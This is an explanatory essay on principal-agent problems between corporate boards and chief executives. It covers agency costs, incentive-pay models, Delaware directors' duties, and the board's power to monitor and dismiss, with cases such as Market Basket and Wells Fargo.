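# Principal-Agent Problems Between Corporate Boards and Chief Executives, and How Boards Monitor Them

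## Owners, directors and chief executives: who delegates what to whom

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has some discretion over how to do it. The agent usually knows more about the task and has partly different goals. A house seller has this problem with an estate agent, and a patient has it with a surgeon. In a large company it matters most at the top, where the board of directors delegates the running of the firm to a chief executive whom the directors see only occasionally. The board can tie the executive's pay to results, require the executive to hold a stake in the firm, monitor the executive's actions and, as a last resort, dismiss the executive. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and none solves the problem completely.

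### From shareholders to the chief executive

Delegation starts with the shareholders. A share is part ownership of a company. Its holder receives a proportional part of whatever the company pays out, can sell the share, and normally gets one vote for it. A large public company has far too many shareholders for them to run it together, so they elect directors, who appoint the chief executive.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs most of the disputes that matter here. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Big firms are managed under the board's direction rather than by it, because most directors have other jobs and leave the managing to the officers.

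According to Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the board keeps the power to hire and dismiss the top managers, set their pay, and approve and monitor major decisions. Shareholders keep a vote on a few matters, such as the choice of directors and auditors, mergers, and the issue of new shares. The board usually delegates oversight of the accounts to an audit committee made up mostly of outside directors (people with no management job at the company). The committee deals directly with the external auditors, the internal auditors and the finance executives, so the chief executive is not the board's only source of financial information.

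Shareholders who want a different chief executive therefore have to go through the directors. Holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove a director with or without cause, and the new directors can then remove the executive. This happened at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Laster (2026), the judge in the resulting lawsuit, recounts the history in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. Arthur Demoulas, the chief executive, owned 28.4% of the company and ran it profitably. Three sisters owned 20.4% each, together a majority. Demoulas saw little need for a board and had told the directors in 2012, "There's only one boss in the company." Over about five years the sisters replaced his allies on the board with three outside directors. In 2025 the new directors suspended Demoulas, and they later dismissed him.

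An earlier board had also dismissed Demoulas, in June 2014. It had the legal right to fire him, but it could not run the stores without him. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, suppliers refused orders and the stores closed. By the end of that year he and his sisters had bought out the cousins who opposed him, and he was chief executive again.

### Ownership without control

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that directors of joint-stock companies manage other people's money, and that nobody should expect them to watch over it with the "same anxious vigilance" as partners watching their own. The modern discussion starts with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Means (1931) had already argued in an article, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, that the ownership of industrial wealth and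 the control over it were coming to lie "less and less in the same hands". To document this, Berle and Means sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them. They classed a company as under management control if no person or small group held as much as 20% of the shares.

Berle and Means had weaker evidence for management control than their book's reputation suggests. Cheffins (2019), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, points out that they classified only 88 of the 200 companies as management-controlled and had direct evidence for just 21 of those. They presumed the rest were, either because nobody could tell who was in control or because the dominant shareholder was another company that managers controlled. In 1940 a federal committee with legal power to demand ownership data repeated the count and found only 61 of the top 200 without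 a controlling owner. But ownership was separating from control. A 1955 study that Cheffins cites found that by 1950 at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1% of the voting stock.

Since then ownership has become partly concentrated again, this time among pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon wrote in 2013 that the premise of dispersed ownership "is now wrong". Cheffins disagrees. He accepts that a few large funds could join forces against a chief executive, but says they have mostly stayed passive. He adds that index funds, which sell themselves on simplicity and low cost, have even less reason to spend money on supervision. Cheffins seems to have the stronger argument about who monitors chief executives, because concentrated ownership helps a board only if some of the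 shareholders are paying attention.

### What delegation costs

Berle and Means described a condition. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave economists a way to price it. By their definition, agency is any contract in which a principal hires an agent to do a job and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal would have wanted. Agency cost is then the sum of three things:

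- what the principal spends on monitoring, which for Jensen and Meckling includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as plain observation;
- what the agent spends on bonding, that is, on guaranteeing good behaviour or promising compensation for bad;
- the residual loss, meaning the harm from the agent's decisions that remains after both.

Suppose a perk, such as a grander office, costs the firm $100 and is worth $60 to the manager. A manager who owns the whole firm declines it because they would bear the full $100. If the manager sells half the shares, they bear only $50 of the cost, so they take the office and gain $10. The other shareholders lose $50, which leaves the manager and shareholders together $40 worse off.

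A manager who holds a fraction α of the shares takes any perk worth more to them than α times its cost. In Jensen and Meckling's example, an owner with 95% of the shares will spend a dollar of the firm's money on anything that brings 95 cents' worth of pleasure. A manager with 1% will spend that dollar for one cent's worth.

If outside shareholders foresee the perk when they buy, the manager who sells them the shares bears its cost. Suppose the firm is worth $1,000 without the perk. A trusting buyer would pay $500 for half. A buyer who does the sum above knows that the manager will take the office and that the firm will then be worth $900, and so pays $450. The manager ends up with $450 in cash, a half share worth $450 and an office worth $60, a total of $960, which is $40 less than before the sale. Jensen and Meckling prove more generally that if buyers judge correctly on average, the seller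 bears the entire fall in the firm's value. They call that fall, here $100, the gross agency cost, and the seller's loss after counting the enjoyment of the perk, here $40, the net agency cost. The manager may still sell if the cash is worth more in another use.

So an owner about to sell shares has reason to want supervision. If an auditor charging $15 could reliably prevent the perk, the seller would end up with $985 instead of $960. For this reason, Jensen and Meckling expected managers to hire independent auditors even if no law required it. But the argument covers only what buyers foresee at the time of sale. If a hired chief executive who never owned the firm takes more than anyone expected, the current shareholders bear the loss.

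Jensen and Meckling thought a bigger problem than perks was probably that a manager with a small stake stops looking hard for profitable new ventures, because the search is tiring and most of the gain goes to other people.

Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe the agent's actions and the agent bears only part of their cost. Hidden information is a separate problem, in which the agent knows something relevant to a decision that the principal does not. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, a survey by Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), describes a model of hidden information by Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues. In the model, a chief executive finds a project and knows what it is worth, but the board does not. If the board has resolved to dismiss an executive who undertakes nothing, the executive may go ahead with a project that will lose money. Checking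 that the executive comes to work would not prevent this, because the board still would not know the project's value.

One remedy is to raise α, since in the perk example anyone who owns more than 60% of the firm turns the office down. Boards don't give chief executives 60% of a large company, but they do pay them partly in shares and options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price within a fixed period. If the fixed price is $50 and the share rises to $70, the executive gains $20. If the share falls to $30, the executive lets the option lapse and loses nothing, while someone who bought the share at $50 has lost $20. Shares and options granted as pay usually vest, meaning they become the executive's own only after a set time or on reaching a target. An executive who leaves sooner normally forfeits them. The right stake depends partly on how much risk the executive can tolerate.

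### The board as an agent

Fama and Jensen asked how large companies survive when the people making the decisions own so little of the outcome. They divide a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the result and handing out rewards (monitoring). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". When a chief executive wants to buy a competitor, for example, the executive finds the target and later merges the two businesses, while the board votes on the purchase and afterwards judges how it went. They argue that wherever decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that last give decision management and decision control to different people. Where one person does both, as in a family shop, that person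 or close relatives tend to own the business.

In support, they cite large professional partnerships, mutual insurers and non-profit bodies, which have very different owners (or none) but still have some kind of board at the top. This is decent evidence that the separation meets a real need, but little evidence of how well any particular board does the job.

Directors' interests, like the chief executive's, can differ from those of shareholders. The Delaware Code does not require directors to own shares, and unless the company's own rules provide otherwise, the board sets its own pay. An outside director of a large company typically owns a tiny part of it. A director who owns 0.1% loses $1 for every $1,000 that a careless vote costs the firm, but bears all the unpleasantness of challenging the chief executive. The board is thus the shareholders' agent and the chief executive's principal,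 and agency costs arise in both relationships.

Fama and Jensen thought reputation would mostly align outside directors' interests with those of owners. Outside directors are mainly senior people from other organisations, and their market value falls if a company collapses or suffers a hostile takeover while they are on its board. That gives them more reason to prevent a disaster than to object to an expensive but survivable mistake. Fama and Jensen also considered it natural for managers to nominate the outside directors. A director who wants another seat might therefore do better with a reputation for being easy to work with.

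They also expected several of the company's top managers to sit on the board, because those managers see the chief executive at work every day and can tell the other directors what they see. Boards have since moved partly away from this and towards independent directors, who have neither a job at the company nor a material tie to its management. Independent directors are freer to act on bad news, but they are in a worse position to learn of it because they don't work at the company.

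### What the law asks of directors

Directors who own few shares may have less reason to be diligent, and in Delaware the threat of a lawsuit makes up for this only in extreme cases. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* summarises for non-lawyers. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to read management's material critically. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person in the position would do, and a company's charter may exempt directors from damages even then. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, who are often the people the directors are supposed to monitor.

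Loyalty means putting the company's interest before one's own, and no charter can waive liability for breaching it. When most of the board has a personal interest in a deal, the directors may have to show that both the process and the price were entirely fair, which is the strictest test Delaware's courts apply. They can avoid this test if informed directors with no interest in the deal approve it, or if disinterested shareholders do. In 2025 the legislature extended these safe harbours to many deals with controlling shareholders, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported.

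Directors' duty of loyalty includes oversight. Under a test from a 2006 judgment, quoted in a teaching text on Open Casebook, directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. In either case, they must have known that they were neglecting their duty. For years the courts dismissed every such claim. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The case became the first of its kind to reach trial, which ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described the directors as likely to win.

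After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's board created a committee on aircraft safety. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of one of the company's jets in flight, and shareholders sued. A Delaware judge dismissed the claims in August 2026. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads the decision as confirming that liability depends on bad faith, so directors who monitor poorly are not liable if they were honestly trying to monitor.

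The business judgment rule covers everything else. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest and they act with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. The Market Basket judgment shows how much discretion this gives directors. Laster found that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors had dismissed him because he resisted oversight and they feared another walkout, not because of any problem with the business. The rule protected them, and it would also have protected disinterested directors who decided in good faith to keep him.

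Directors occasionally pay investors with their own money, as they did after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in scandal. Adams and colleagues report that Enron's directors paid $168 million after the company's fraud, $13 million of it their own money and the rest from insurers, and that WorldCom's directors paid $36 million, half of it their own.

### Why comparing firms misleads

Neither ownership nor the law guarantees that a board will monitor the chief executive, so researchers want to know which boards do and whether monitoring improves company results. They can't compare firms with and without boards, because every corporation has one, and outsiders can rarely see how directors behave. Researchers have therefore mostly compared companies on features they can count, such as the number of directors or the proportion from outside the company, and looked at whether these go with better results.

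Adams and colleagues use a graph of two firms to show why comparing firms can give the wrong idea of how board size affects performance. Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Firm 1 has a simple business and does best with 7 directors, when it earns 12% on its assets; with 13 it would earn 9%. Firm 2 has a sprawling business that needs more kinds of expertise. It does best with 13 directors, when it earns 8%; with 7 it would earn 5%. Each firm has chosen the board size that suits it, but a researcher who sees only that the firm with 7 directors earns 12% and the firm with 13 earns 8% could conclude that large boards hurt performance. If Firm 2 cut six directors on that advice, its return would fall to 5% instead of rising to 12%.

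This problem is called endogeneity. Firms choose their boards and pay plans to fit their circumstances, so those circumstances may explain a difference in results between firms. According to the survey, no real study is as naive as the example. Statistical controls remove some of the problem, but they can account only for circumstances that researchers have measured.

A firm's performance can also shape its board. In a model by Hermalin and Weisbach, a chief executive who has done well is hard to replace and uses that strength to bargain for a less independent board. Good results then appear alongside weak boards that did not cause them. Adams and colleagues add that an arrangement that looks bad may be the best a firm could manage, since competition tends to weed out avoidable mistakes. This argument deserves some weight, but not too much, because a board may also reflect entrenchment, the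 chief executive's ability to keep the job when shareholders would gain from a replacement. In that case, the board was not chosen for the shareholders' benefit.

Formal theory can show which explanations are internally consistent, but often not which one is correct. One explanation is that large boards monitor less because each director leaves the work to the others. In a simple model that Adams and colleagues give, N directors share the benefit of their combined effort equally, and each one's cost of effort e is e^(γ+1)/(γ+1), where γ measures how steeply the work gets harder. Each director then supplies (1/N)^(1/γ), and the total is N times that. Each director does less on a larger board, but whether the total falls depends on γ, which nobody has measured. Going from 4 directors to 16 doubles the total from 2 to 4 if γ = 2, but cuts it from 1/4 to 1/16 if γ = ½.

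Company records cover thousands of firms over decades and show which factors are correlated. To identify causes, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event such as a new stock-exchange rule that changes boards for reasons unrelated to a firm's own prospects. The findings apply to the firms the rule forced to change and may not apply to other firms. Board minutes and votes show directors' conduct directly, but researchers have obtained them from only a few companies. In a controlled experiment, the researcher assigns incentives randomly, which eliminates endogeneity, but the stakes are small and nobody is running a real company. Documented cases, especially those with sworn testimony, each cover a single boardroom but can reveal why the directors acted. Data on profits and dismissals alone would show that Market Basket fired its chief executive while the company was successful,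 but not why.

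## Theory of incentive pay and equity stakes

A larger stake gives a chief executive more reason to act as an owner would, but few executives could afford to own a large company outright, and a large stake also exposes them to luck. A recession or a fall in the oil price can wipe out the gains from a year of good decisions. An executive with a large stake in one company cannot spread their money over many, as shareholders can, and will want extra pay for bearing the risk. Much of the theory of incentive pay is about how large the stake should be, given this extra cost.

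### The linear contract

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed the standard model in the 1980s, and Holmström explains it in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). A chief executive chooses an amount of effort, e. Effort means anything that helps the firm but that the executive would rather not do, including giving up a pet project. Its cost to the executive is ce²/2, so each additional unit is harder than the last. Output is e plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². The board sees output but not effort, and pays a fixed salary s plus a share b of output.

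A risk-averse person values uncertain pay at less than its average. Under the model's assumptions, the discount is half the executive's risk aversion, r, times the variance of pay. That variance is b²σ², because the executive receives only a share b of the noise. The job is therefore worth this much to the executive:

s + be − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2

One more unit of effort earns the executive b and costs ce, so the executive stops at e = b/c. The salary does not affect effort because the executive receives it either way.

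The board keeps (1 − b)e − s on average. When we add the two sides together, the pay cancels out and leaves the surplus:

e − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2

The board wants this total to be as large as possible, because it can then set s just high enough for the executive to accept the job and keep the rest. Substituting b/c for e gives b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2. At the maximum, the slope with respect to b is zero:

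1/c − b/c − rbσ² = 0, and so b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

The best share of output to pay the executive is smaller if the executive is more averse to risk, if output is a less reliable sign of effort, or if effort is so burdensome that incentives barely change it.

Suppose c = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 1. The best share is then 1/3 and the surplus is 1/6. If the board could see effort and write it into the contract, it would pay a fixed salary in return for e = 1, and the surplus would be 1/2. Moral hazard therefore reduces the surplus by two-thirds. Now suppose a better measure of performance cuts σ² to 0.25.

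| | Share b | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy measure (σ² = 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Better measure (σ² = 0.25), same share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/36 | 1/4 |
| Better measure, best share | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Contract on effort itself | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The better measure is worth up to 1/6 to the board. Half of that gain comes from reducing the executive's risk. The other half comes only if the board also doubles the executive's share, which the lower risk makes worthwhile. Monitoring and incentive pay thus reinforce each other, because the gain from a better measure rises with the share the board already pays, from nothing under a flat salary to a lot under a large share.

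This result depends on risk aversion. If r = 0, the formula gives b = 1 whatever the noise. The executive in effect buys the firm's output for a fixed price, works as hard as an owner would, and needs no monitoring. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed more generally that there is no gain from monitoring the action of a risk-neutral agent. But a risk-neutral executive may still lack the money to buy a company or cover its losses.

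Many real bonus plans have a threshold instead of a constant share, and in theory a threshold can do better. James Mirrlees found that if the noise in results follows a normal distribution, a board can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome. The board pays a fixed salary and severely penalizes results so bad that a hard-working agent would almost never produce them. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. The scheme works only because the agent chooses effort once, without seeing how the year is going.

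A salesperson who sees late in the month that a monthly target is out of reach, or already met, can hold back sales to get a head start on the next month. Under a linear contract, each additional sale earns the same amount regardless of earlier sales, so the salesperson has no reason to delay it. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that, under particular assumptions about risk and noise, a linear contract is best for an agent who can adjust effort continuously.

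### Separating effort from luck

A board can sometimes improve its measure of performance without watching the executive more closely. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that additional information improves a contract that already depends on output if and only if it reveals something about the agent's action that output does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal can meet this condition, although the board should give it little weight.

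Insurance against burglary is a simple example. Suppose that locking the doors makes a break-in less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes. The insurer should charge the customer a fixed amount after any break-in, to give them a reason to lock up, and cover the rest of the loss. The size of the loss is no evidence of whether the doors were locked, so making the customer pay more for a larger loss would add risk without adding any incentive.

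For a chief executive, an obvious extra signal is how rival companies did. The executive does not control rivals' results, but they help to show how much of the company's own result came from conditions across the industry. Economists call linking pay to them relative performance evaluation. Suppose that in the example above three-quarters of the variance in output comes from industry-wide shocks, and that rivals' average output shows those shocks exactly. If the board pays on the difference between the company's output and the rivals' average, σ² falls from 1 to 0.25, and the surplus doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, as it did with the better measure.

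Ordinary shares and options gain value when the whole market rises. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in 2004 that chief executives should not keep such windfalls. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, several other researchers have also used the informativeness principle, testing whether executive pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that contracts leave out.

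Holmström thinks that filtering luck out of executive pay is often right, but not always. The head of an oil company cannot change the oil price but does decide how much to invest in response to it. If pay did not depend on the price, the executive would have less reason to make that decision well. Basing pay on comparisons between people who work together can also backfire, since each gains when the others do badly.

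The benefit of filtering luck out of a chief executive's pay may also be small. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, show that the gain from a more precise measure shrinks towards zero as the agency problem gets weaker. Precise measures cost money, so a board with a mild problem could reasonably accept some pay for luck. A contract that ignores rivals' performance is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not proof that the board has failed.

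### Work the board cannot measure

A chief executive has many tasks, and a board can measure performance on some, such as raising quarterly profit, much more easily than on others, such as keeping products safe or customers loyal. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when such tasks compete for the agent's time. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill whatever was on the test.

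In a simple version of their model, each extra unit of measured work displaces k units of unmeasured work. A unit of measured work is worth 1 to the firm and a unit of unmeasured work is worth p. With c = 1, and an agent who does some unmeasured work without any reward for it, the best share of measured output is:

b = (1 − kp) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

If k = 0, the formula is the same as in the previous model, and the share is again 1/3 with r = 2 and σ² = 1. If k = 1/2 and the two kinds of work are equally valuable, the share falls to 1/5. If the unmeasured work is twice as valuable, the share falls to zero, even if the board can measure the other work perfectly. Each extra unit of measured work then gains the firm 1 but also loses it 1, because it displaces half a unit of unmeasured work worth 2 per unit.

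Holmström and Milgrom also describe a starker case, in which a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation. The owner can see whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and does not mind how it is divided between speed and care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives the builder a reason to put all the effort into speed. If a house renovated without care is worthless, the owner should offer no bonus at all. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, so this reason for weak incentives is separate from the one in the linear model.

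Wells Fargo, an American bank, shows how expensive the problem can be. It gave its branch managers demanding sales targets and measured their performance daily. Some opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. According to Holmström, these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned, and the chief executive eventually resigned. Holmström considers the damage to the bank's reputation by far the biggest loss.

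One remedy Holmström and Milgrom propose is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, who is paid something closer to a salary. A board can't divide a chief executive's job much in this way, because the chief executive is responsible for the whole company, but it can tie pay to a broader measure, such as the share price. The share price reflects safety and reputation to the extent that investors can see them, so a safety defect won't lower it until somebody finds the defect. Even so, paying an executive in shares should distort their priorities less than a bonus for sales growth does.

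Boards can also use rules in place of money. Holmström and Milgrom argue that a firm should restrict an agent's outside activities most when it has trouble measuring and rewarding the work it wants. An employee on a fixed wage, unlike a salesperson on commission, loses no pay by spending the afternoon on private business. By the same reasoning, a board that weakens a chief executive's bonus to protect unmeasured work has a greater need to limit spending and require board approval for major decisions.

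### Options, vesting and time

Options spare the executive the losses that shareholders bear when the price falls, which changes the executive's appetite for risk. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and its chief executive has options to buy at $50. A proposed acquisition would take the price to either $80 or $10, with equal probability. The average is $45, an expected loss to shareholders of $5 a share. Each option would be worth either $30 or nothing, an average of $15, whereas it would bring the executive nothing if the price stayed at $50. An executive who cared only about average pay would therefore make the acquisition if they held options but reject it if they held shares.

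Some of this appetite for risk can be useful. An executive with most of their wealth in the company's shares may turn down a risky project that well-diversified shareholders would want, such as one with an equal chance of making the shares worth $75 or $35. Options can offset that caution, but how much depends on the exercise price. If the executive could buy at $5 instead of $50, each option would be worth $45 without the acquisition and $40 on average with it, so the executive would lose the same $5 as a shareholder. Options granted at the market price therefore behave more like shares as the price rises, and may no longer encourage the risk-taking the board wanted.

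Options also complicate the rule that better performance measurement strengthens incentives. Chaigneau and colleagues consider an executive who is indifferent to risk but whose pay cannot fall below zero. If the exercise price is very high, the options pay out only if the executive is lucky as well as hardworking. Reducing noise in the performance measure then makes a payout less likely, so the executive has less reason to try. A board that measures performance more precisely may therefore also have to lower the exercise price.

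Even ordinary shares create poor incentives if the executive can sell them too soon. Suppose cutting maintenance adds $1 to a $50 share this year, because profits rise and investors do not know why. In the third year the machines fail and the price drops to $47. An executive whose shares vest after one year can sell at $51 and gain $1 a share from the cut. One whose shares vest after four years gets $47 and would have done better to pay for the maintenance.

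The informativeness principle supports long vesting because later results provide information about earlier decisions. Holmström argues that long vesting, unlike pay that filters out the oil price, is unlikely to distort what a chief executive does. He calls it "clearly unsound" that companies in the 1990s let executives sell their options so quickly, and he thinks vesting periods may still be too short. However, long vesting makes executives bear risk for longer, so they will want more pay in return, and after they leave, the company's results also reflect their successor's work.

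### Small stakes in large companies

A chief executive's better strategy or more efficient way of working can spread through the whole company, so its value grows with the company's size. The linear model misses this because it assumes that a unit of effort adds the same amount to output at a small company as at a large one. *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium* (Edmans, Gabaix and Landier, 2009) rebuilds the theory so that the effect of effort grows with company size.

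If a chief executive owns 0.5% of a $1 billion company, a strategy that is pleasant to pursue but lowers the company's value by 5% would cost that executive $250,000. The same strategy would cost an executive with a 0.5% stake in a $20 billion company $5 million. The second executive has much more to lose, so a smaller percentage stake would be enough to deter them.

Edmans and colleagues also assume that executives value leisure and pet projects in proportion to their pay, as people tend to spend more on most things when they earn more. The temptation is then a percentage of pay, and the damage is a percentage of company value. In their basic model, incentives depend on the fraction of the executive's pay that consists of shares, which should be the same at companies of every size. The executive's percentage stake equals this fraction times pay, divided by the company's value. Pay rises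 roughly with the cube root of company value, so the percentage stake should vary with value to the power −2/3. If one company is eight times as large as another, its chief executive should earn twice as much and own a quarter as large a percentage of the company. The exponent they estimated from company data was −0.61, which is statistically indistinguishable from the prediction.

Edmans and colleagues calculate that the stakes executives actually hold are enough to deter a harmful strategy unless its private benefit exceeds about 0.9 times a year's pay. This is a good reply to the complaint that executives of large companies must have weak incentives because they own so little of them. The model does not show that boards set pay well in general, and Edmans and colleagues accept that other common features of pay, such as hidden pensions and the lack of relative performance evaluation, may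 come from executives taking more than they should.

The model also does not have the trade-off central to the linear contract. At a large company, full effort is worth so much more than it costs that the board should always want it, however volatile the business is. This implies that volatility does not affect how large a stake the executive should hold, whereas under the linear model executives of volatile companies should hold smaller stakes.

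Perks are an exception because their cost does not grow with the company. An executive who owns 0.5% of a company bears $50,000 of the cost of a $10 million jet, whatever the company's size. Even an executive who took a year's pay of $10 million in shares of the $20 billion company would own only 0.05% and bear $5,000. Edmans and colleagues conclude that boards should control perks by monitoring them directly. Monitoring therefore replaces incentive pay for perks, rather than making it work better as in the linear model.

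### Incentives without a contract

An executive may work hard without a bonus or shares, because this year's results affect next year's pay and job offers. In Holmström's model of these career concerns, nobody, including the executive, knows the executive's ability at first, and employers learn about it from results.

Suppose output is ability plus effort plus noise, and that ability and noise each have a variance of 1. Employers will then attribute half of any surprise in output to ability and half to luck. If they compete for talent, an extra unit of output this year raises the executive's pay next year by half a unit. With c = 1 and no discounting, the executive chooses e = 1/2, more than the 1/3 produced by the best contract with the noisy measure. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it does not make the executive look more able, but slacking would make the executive look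 less able than they are.

The incentive weakens as employers learn how able an executive is. If ability does not change, after eight years of results they will attribute only a tenth of a new surprise to ability. An executive close to retirement may have no next job to think about. Long-serving and older executives therefore need explicit incentives more than new ones do. The board learns about ability from the same results, and may dismiss the executive because of what it learns.

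Career concerns can also be too strong. An executive who wants to impress future employers will favour achievements that outsiders can see over less visible work, even without a bonus that rewards them. Holmström notes that a firm can weaken these incentives by making pay and promotion respond less to performance. A board has less control over a chief executive's reputation, because other companies and investors form their own opinions.

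### Plans the board never hears about

All of these models assume that the board knows what the executive could do and only has to get them to do it. Often, only the executive knows which plans are possible. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) shows that incentive pay can then give an executive a reason to hide the best plan.

In their example, a company will either succeed or fail. Suppose success is worth $100 million and has a 20% chance if the executive does nothing new. Carrying out a new plan costs the executive effort worth $6 million. Once the executive discloses a plan, the board can verify its chance of success, but it cannot see whether the executive does the work. It therefore offers a bonus for success that is just large enough to make the work worthwhile. The bonus times the increase in the chance of success must be at least $6 million.

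In this example, an executive must put in $6 million worth of effort to carry out a plan and receives a bonus only if it succeeds. Under one plan, this effort raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, to 50%, so the board must offer a bonus of $20 million. The executive expects to receive $10 million, for a gain of $4 million after effort. Under a better plan, the same effort raises the chance by 60 points, to 80%, and the board needs to offer only $10 million. The executive expects $8 million and gains $2 million. The board can offer a smaller bonus under the better plan because effort is more effective.

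An executive who has both plans will therefore disclose only the weaker one. This doubles the executive's gain and cuts the board's expected profit after pay from $72 million to $40 million.

The board can solve this by promising a fixed salary of $2 million to an executive who discloses the better plan. The executive then gains $4 million either way and has no reason to hide the plan, and the board expects $70 million. The $10 million bonus already motivates effort, so the salary serves only to reward disclosure. The board could instead raise the bonus to $12.5 million at the same average cost, but an executive who dislikes risk would prefer the salary. In the linear model the salary only persuades the executive to take the job, whereas here it also affects what the board learns.

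Another way to encourage disclosure is to make the weaker plan less attractive to the executive. If the board approves that plan only half the time, the executive's expected gain from it falls to $2 million, and the board no longer needs to add a salary to the better plan. But when only the weaker plan is available, the board rejects a profitable project half the time, and its expected profit falls from $40 million to $30 million. In this example, the policy is worthwhile only if the executive is more than five times as likely to have the better plan as to have only the weaker one. Gan and Li find that with a range of possible plans, the best policy can combine the two methods. The board approves middling plans only some of the time, and it always approves the best plans and adds a salary to them.

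These results depend on the board keeping its word. Once the executive has disclosed a plan, the board would do better to approve it if it is profitable and drop the extra salary. Gan and Li assume that the board can commit in advance not to do this. They also assume that it can judge any plan accurately and immediately, which is hard for directors who visit the company a few times a year. An executive who doubts the board's promises or its judgement may still hide the best plan.

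## Theory of monitoring, advice and dismissal

Pay can influence what a chief executive does, but it cannot make a poor chief executive good. A board therefore also has to assess the executive's ability and be willing to appoint someone else. Most formal models of boards are about this kind of monitoring. Adams and colleagues doubt that directors can often detect wrongdoing directly, since they depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes journalists to uncover it.

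### Monitoring as an option to replace

Suppose a chief executive's ability, measured by what the executive will add to the company's value, is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and nobody knows which. A replacement would add 0 on average. If the board learns nothing, it expects 0 whether it keeps the executive or not. If it learns the executive's ability exactly, it will keep an executive worth 1 half the time and appoint a replacement worth 0 the other half. It then expects 0.5, so the information is worth 0.5.

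Now suppose good results have raised the chance of high ability to 3/4. A board that learns nothing more keeps the executive and expects 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. A board with perfect information expects 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The information is now worth only 0.25, because it is less likely to change the decision. Economists compare the power of dismissal to an option, because the board can replace the executive but does not have to. It benefits if the executive turns out well and can limit the loss if not.

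Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose the board commissions a review that reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. At even odds, a favourable review raises the chance of high ability to 70%, which makes the executive worth 0.4 on average, and the board replaces the executive after an unfavourable one. The two verdicts are equally likely, so the review is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. But if the chance of high ability starts at 3/4, an unfavourable review lowers it only to about 56%. The board would keep the executive anyway, so the review is worth nothing. Even a very noisy signal of effort can improve a pay contract, but evidence about ability helps with dismissal only if it could change the board's decision.

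The option also loses value if dismissal is disruptive. If removing the executive costs the company 0.6, perfect information at even odds is worth 0.2 instead of 0.5. If it costs more than 1, the board should keep even an executive it knows to be poor, so it has no reason to investigate. Market Basket suffered such disruption after its directors dismissed Demoulas in 2014, when employees' protests stopped deliveries and customers boycotted the chain.

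Monitoring can matter more in a recession. Adams and colleagues show this with a model, based on work by Song and Thakor, in which the board can block a project. Suppose the project earns r plus the executive's ability, where r reflects the state of the economy. If r is 1.5, even a poor executive's project earns 0.5, so the board approves it regardless of what it knows about the executive. If r is 0, a poor executive's project loses 1, and if good and poor executives are equally likely, knowing which type is proposing the project is worth 0.5 to the board. It may therefore be sensible for a board to be stricter in a recession than in a boom.

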